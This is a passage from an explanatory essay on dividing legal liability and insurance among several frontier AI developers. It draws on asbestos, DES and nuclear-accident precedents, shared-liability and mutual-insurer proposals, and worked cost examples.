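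In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court went further and held that a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy remained liable even if it could prove that the mother had taken another company's pills, because its liability reflected the risk it had created for the public. This rule comes closest to making A, B and C pay for their parts of a joint risk. But in 2001 the same court refused to apply market-share liability to handguns, partly because different manufacturers' sales practices created different amounts of risk. AI developers could make a similar objection. If a court measured market share by users, A would owe 62.5% of the damages and C only about 6%, even though C is the most careless with each user.

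English courts have divided liability directly by risk. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after more than one employer negligently exposed them to it. A claimant normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's negligence. The workers could not show this because scientists could not tell which exposure had caused the disease. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that it was enough to show that an employer had materially increased the risk.

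In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that an employer liable under the *Fairchild* exception should pay only for its share of the risk, which a court could estimate from the length and intensity of the exposure. Workers would therefore lose part of their compensation if a former employer was insolvent. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma less than three months later. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, each responsible employer is liable for the whole loss and can claim contribution from the others. The *Barker* rule still applies to other diseases covered by the exception, such as some cases of lung cancer.

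The table, in millions of dollars, applies these rules to the $1.4 billion loss. It assumes that a court would base contribution on the developers' yearly risks, and that B and C can pay.

| Rule | A's share | B's share | C's share | What victims receive if A pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability, alternative liability or the Compensation Act | 600 | 500 | 300 | 1,400 (B pays 875 and C 525) |
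| Share of the risk, as in *Barker* | 600 | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Market share, measured by users | 875 | 437.5 | 87.5 | 525 |

The rules differ mainly in who bears the cost of A's bankruptcy. Joint liability puts it on B and C, who may have been able to pressure A, while the other two rules put it on the victims.

English courts have kept the *Fairchild* exception narrow, and a judge might hesitate to extend it to AI, since evidence would often be missing because developers had not kept records. A regulator could prevent many of these disputes, except those over open-weight models, by requiring developers to keep usage records for several years.

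### The defence that rivals would have caused the harm anyway

A developer with a competitor clause may weaken its safeguards on the grounds that a rival's model is already just as dangerous. Williams and colleagues warn that this reasoning could fail in court. They imagine a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma. Each mining company could argue that protecting him would have made no difference, because the other four would still have made him ill. If courts accepted this, all five would escape liability. Courts in some jurisdictions would instead set aside the "but for" test and hold each company liable, even though the worker would have become ill without its negligence.

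The mining example had more than enough causes to produce the harm, unlike *Fairchild*, where nobody knew which exposure had mattered. American courts have long dealt with a simpler version of the mining problem. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railway may have merged with another before it burned the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a material element in the damage, even if the other fire would have caused the same damage.

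By analogy, if attackers used models from developers A, B and C when any two would have been enough, C could not avoid liability by showing that A's and B's models were sufficient. The analogy is weaker if the attackers used only A's model. A probably still could not avoid liability by showing that B's model would have worked equally well, but B and C would not be liable, because the attackers didn't use their models. Liability can therefore give A a reason to make its model safer even when the models are interchangeable and A could truthfully report that its model adds no risk.

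Showing that the whole industry was equally careless is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court found the tugs unfit for the voyage, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Williams and colleagues add that a developer may be in a worse position if it recognized a risk, introduced safeguards and then relaxed them because of a rival. Such a developer could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable. They don't offer a full legal analysis, and the result would depend on the jurisdiction and the evidence.

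### Liability law for AI in 2026

No jurisdiction appears to have a special liability rule for catastrophes involving several frontier developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on enforcement by the state and don't give victims a new right to sue, so victims depend mainly on ordinary tort law. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented developers from arguing that they aren't responsible because their AI acted autonomously. They can still contest causation or blame someone else, so AB 316 would not settle a dispute between A, B and C.

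There are few precedents for dividing liability among AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes seven families' lawsuits, filed in November 2025 over chatbots that allegedly induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, as some of the earliest tests of developers' liability. Such cases provide little guidance on harm caused by several developers, because it is usually clear which chatbot the person used. Competing bills in Congress are unlikely to advance soon, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, and politicians and companies disagree about whether to shield developers from liability.

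The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require victims to prove negligence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Companies responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. But the directive covers only individuals' injuries, property damage and loss of data, so a power company could not use it to recover its losses from a cyberattack. Victims would still need to connect the harm to a particular product.

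A group of UK legal experts published a draft statement in January 2026 on how existing private law in England and Wales applies to harm from AI. Reed and colleagues, who cite the statement, propose that regulators allocate responsibility within a supply chain according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. Their proposal could help divide responsibility between a developer and a company that adapts its model, but it is harder to apply to A, B and C, who contribute to the same total risk but don't control one another.

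### When the damage exceeds what a developer can pay

Liability deters a developer only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and A could pay $20 billion, B $1 billion and C $4 billion. A's 0.6% yearly risk then costs the public an expected $600 million a year but costs A only $120 million. B's 0.5% risk costs the public $500 million but costs B only $5 million. Lawyers call a company that can't pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof".

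Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when an AI developer causes a disaster and can't pay for all the damage, the other developers should pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula could estimate from computing power, model size and AI revenue. The idea comes from American insurance, where insurers in a state help pay the claims of one that fails. Friedman expects developers to watch one another more closely and share safety tools if they have to pay for one another's disasters.

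In the example, the scheme would give C a large stake in its rivals' safety. If C were liable only for catastrophes it caused, its expected loss would be $12 million a year (0.3% of $4 billion). If a catastrophe caused by any of the three could bankrupt it, that figure would rise to about $56 million, nearly four fifths of it from A and B. But the victims of a catastrophe caused by A would receive only $5 billion more ($25 billion instead of $20 billion), and all three developers would be ruined. C would also gain little from reducing its share of the bill, because it couldn't pay even the reduced share. Halving its own risk would cut its share of A's unpaid $80 billion from $30 billion to about $18 billion.

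Sharing costs can also make a developer less careful because its rivals will pay part of the bill, a problem known as moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own funds. He acknowledges that it may sometimes be better to keep that company in business, for instance if it is close to an important safety breakthrough. The law could then have rivals pay sooner and treat their payments as loans that the company must repay.

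### How nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

American nuclear operators already pay for one another's accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, compensation for the public comes in two layers:

- **Individual insurance.** The operator of each site with a large reactor must have $500 million of private liability insurance.
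- **Shared payments.** If the damage exceeds that amount, all operators of large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in instalments of at most $24.7 million a year. A 5% surcharge can raise the total to about $166 million.

With about 95 reactors, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion, based on figures adjusted in 2023 and 2024. This is also the limit on liability for one accident. If the damage exceeds the limit, the law commits Congress to consider further compensation but doesn't guarantee an amount. Operators have never had to make the shared payments, even after the Three Mile Island accident, so nobody knows how well they would work.

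The yearly limit on instalments makes it less likely that one accident will bankrupt the whole industry, which could happen under Friedman's scheme in the example. But it works partly because there are so many reactors. If six AI developers had to provide the same shared layer, each would owe about $2.6 billion. A could probably afford this over several years, but B could not.

The shared payment is the same for well-run and badly run reactors, so it does less to reward safety than the individual insurance, and little overall. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the individual insurance, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums according to the results. Nuclear operators therefore have one obligation that is the same for all of them and another that varies with inspection findings.

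European countries add public money to private insurance for nuclear accidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes three layers of funding under the Paris Convention and related agreements: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the participating countries together.

Nuclear operators also review one another's safety through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded after Three Mile Island. Public support for nuclear power in the United States had fallen from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. The institute's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the grades can affect what operators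 pay to insure their own property.

Peer review did not always work without a regulator. The institute criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sharply criticized the owner's leadership, and the owner's top executives left. Peer pressure was more effective once the regulator had shown it would shut the plant.

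### A mutual insurer for frontier developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. The mutual would enforce safety standards, pool money for safety research and have members review one another's incidents. The paper argues that liability law alone is not enough, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements negotiated by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

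All three work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that would gain from a larger market for AI insurance. Kvist, one of its founders, previously worked at Anthropic. The company did not fund Trout's 2025 paper, which describes in more detail how a mutual could work:

- **Membership.** The law would require only the few developers at the frontier to have insurance against specified catastrophes. They could not meet this requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent.
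- **Cover and premiums.** Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The mutual would return any surplus to its members, so premiums should be lower than a commercial insurer's.
- **Standards and expertise.** Insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks particular safeguards. Developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies do with their institute.
- **A fallback.** If developers failed to form a mutual, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly.

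Trout argues that mutuals tend to prevent losses better than insurers owned by outside investors, because the members benefit directly and know a lot about one another's work. A mutual would also have its own money at stake in its safety assessments, unlike an auditor hired by a developer. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this argument for compulsory liability insurance in general. But A, B and C would own the mutual, so they could press it to be lenient with all of them. Independent directors and a regulator with access to the mutual's findings would reduce this danger.

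Such a mutual's strongest power would be to refuse cover. If the law made insurance compulsory, a developer without it would have to stop its frontier work. That threat would make the mutual's standards much harder to ignore than a voluntary accord, but it would also let A and C exclude B from the market by setting standards that only large companies could afford. A developer would therefore need a right to appeal to someone other than its competitors.

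### Objections to pooling

A mutual might be far too small for the losses it is meant to cover. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of another AI insurer told the paper that cover worth billions of dollars "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

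Suppose A, B and C each bought $2 billion of cover, and a catastrophe at any one of them would use up that developer's full cover. Their expected claims would be $12 million, $10 million and $6 million a year. If the mutual collected only this $28 million a year, it would need more than 70 years of premiums to pay for one catastrophe. It would need a lot of capital from the start, or the right to collect more from its members after a disaster. A failure of the misuse-detection tool that all three share could also lead to three claims at once, totaling $6 billion.

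AI Frontiers suggests catastrophe bonds as another source of money. Investors in these bonds lose their money if a specified disaster happens. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists the bonds among the possible tools, along with a developer mutual and government guarantees. A government guarantee would protect victims best, but giving it to developers free of charge would weaken their incentive to prevent harm.

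Pooling might also make careful developers subsidize careless ones. If A, B and C paid equal premiums, each would pay about $9.3 million a year, over 50% more than C's expected claims and 22% less than A's. Friedman would reduce this subsidy by linking premiums to risk and offering more cover to members with better safety practices. But insurers struggle to estimate how risky a particular company's technology is. Trout concedes this but replies that insurers can still require specific safeguards or charge more for larger-scale operations. Charging by scale would discourage rapid expansion but would not reward A for being more careful with each user.

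High premiums could hurt small developers most. Trout estimates that commercial insurers would charge about 6 to 10% of the maximum payout for cover of a few hundred million dollars. If the rate for $2 billion of cover were 6%, each developer would pay $120 million a year, equal to 0.6% of A's revenue, 6% of C's and 40% of B's. A mutual might charge less, and Trout suggests that smaller developers could buy less cover. B could then pay its premiums more easily, but less insurance money would be available to people harmed by its model, which is almost as risky as A's.

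Another objection is that insurance pays only if someone can establish who is liable. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes making developers alone liable for certain catastrophes, whether or not they were negligent. Victims would no longer have to prove negligence or choose between a developer and its suppliers, but they might still not know whether to blame A, B or C. A mutual that insured all three could avoid this problem by paying the victims first and dividing the cost among its members later.

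Removing the need to prove negligence would also improve the mutual's incentives. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. Trout points out that a single insurer for the whole industry could therefore reduce its payouts by keeping safety standards low. If developers had to pay for harm regardless of fault, the mutual could reduce its payouts only by preventing harm or disputing what caused it.

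Members of a mutual could also use it to collude. They would discuss safety practices and incidents, and competition law limits how far rivals can agree on standards or delays. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably be lawful, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The exemption could cover safety standards and incident reports while leaving agreements on prices or release dates illegal unless a regulator approved them.

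### Whether pooling can replace duties set in advance

Pooling can make developers pay for more of the risk they create, but it doesn't limit that risk. A, B and C could pay every premium while their combined yearly risk stayed at 1.39%. If the public considers any risk above 1% intolerable, a regulator still has to require the developers to reduce it to that level.

Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* raises the more basic objection that insurance and compensation funds assume a company can pay for the harm afterwards. No payment could make up for the deaths of millions of people, and there might be no functioning court to order it. The article therefore calls for licensing and independent testing before release. This argument is strongest for the worst catastrophes, but the victims of a $1.4 billion cyberattack would still need compensation.

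The main advocates of pooling don't claim that it can replace regulation. Friedman presents shared liability as an addition to other rules, and says it would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable. Trout worries that effective private oversight could discourage governments from building their own expertise, but notes that insurers sometimes develop a standard that governments later require. He is most critical of compensation funds that charge companies a fixed fee regardless of their safety, such as the American oil spill fund, and considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

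A mutual could still make the regulator's work easier. It would have to measure A, B and C in the same way to set premiums, so the regulator could combine its figures. If the regulator ordered A to cut its risk from 0.6% to 0.4%, the mutual could check the improvement and reduce A's premium by a third. But the mutual would have no reason of its own to keep the total risk to 1%, because it could cover a higher total by charging more.
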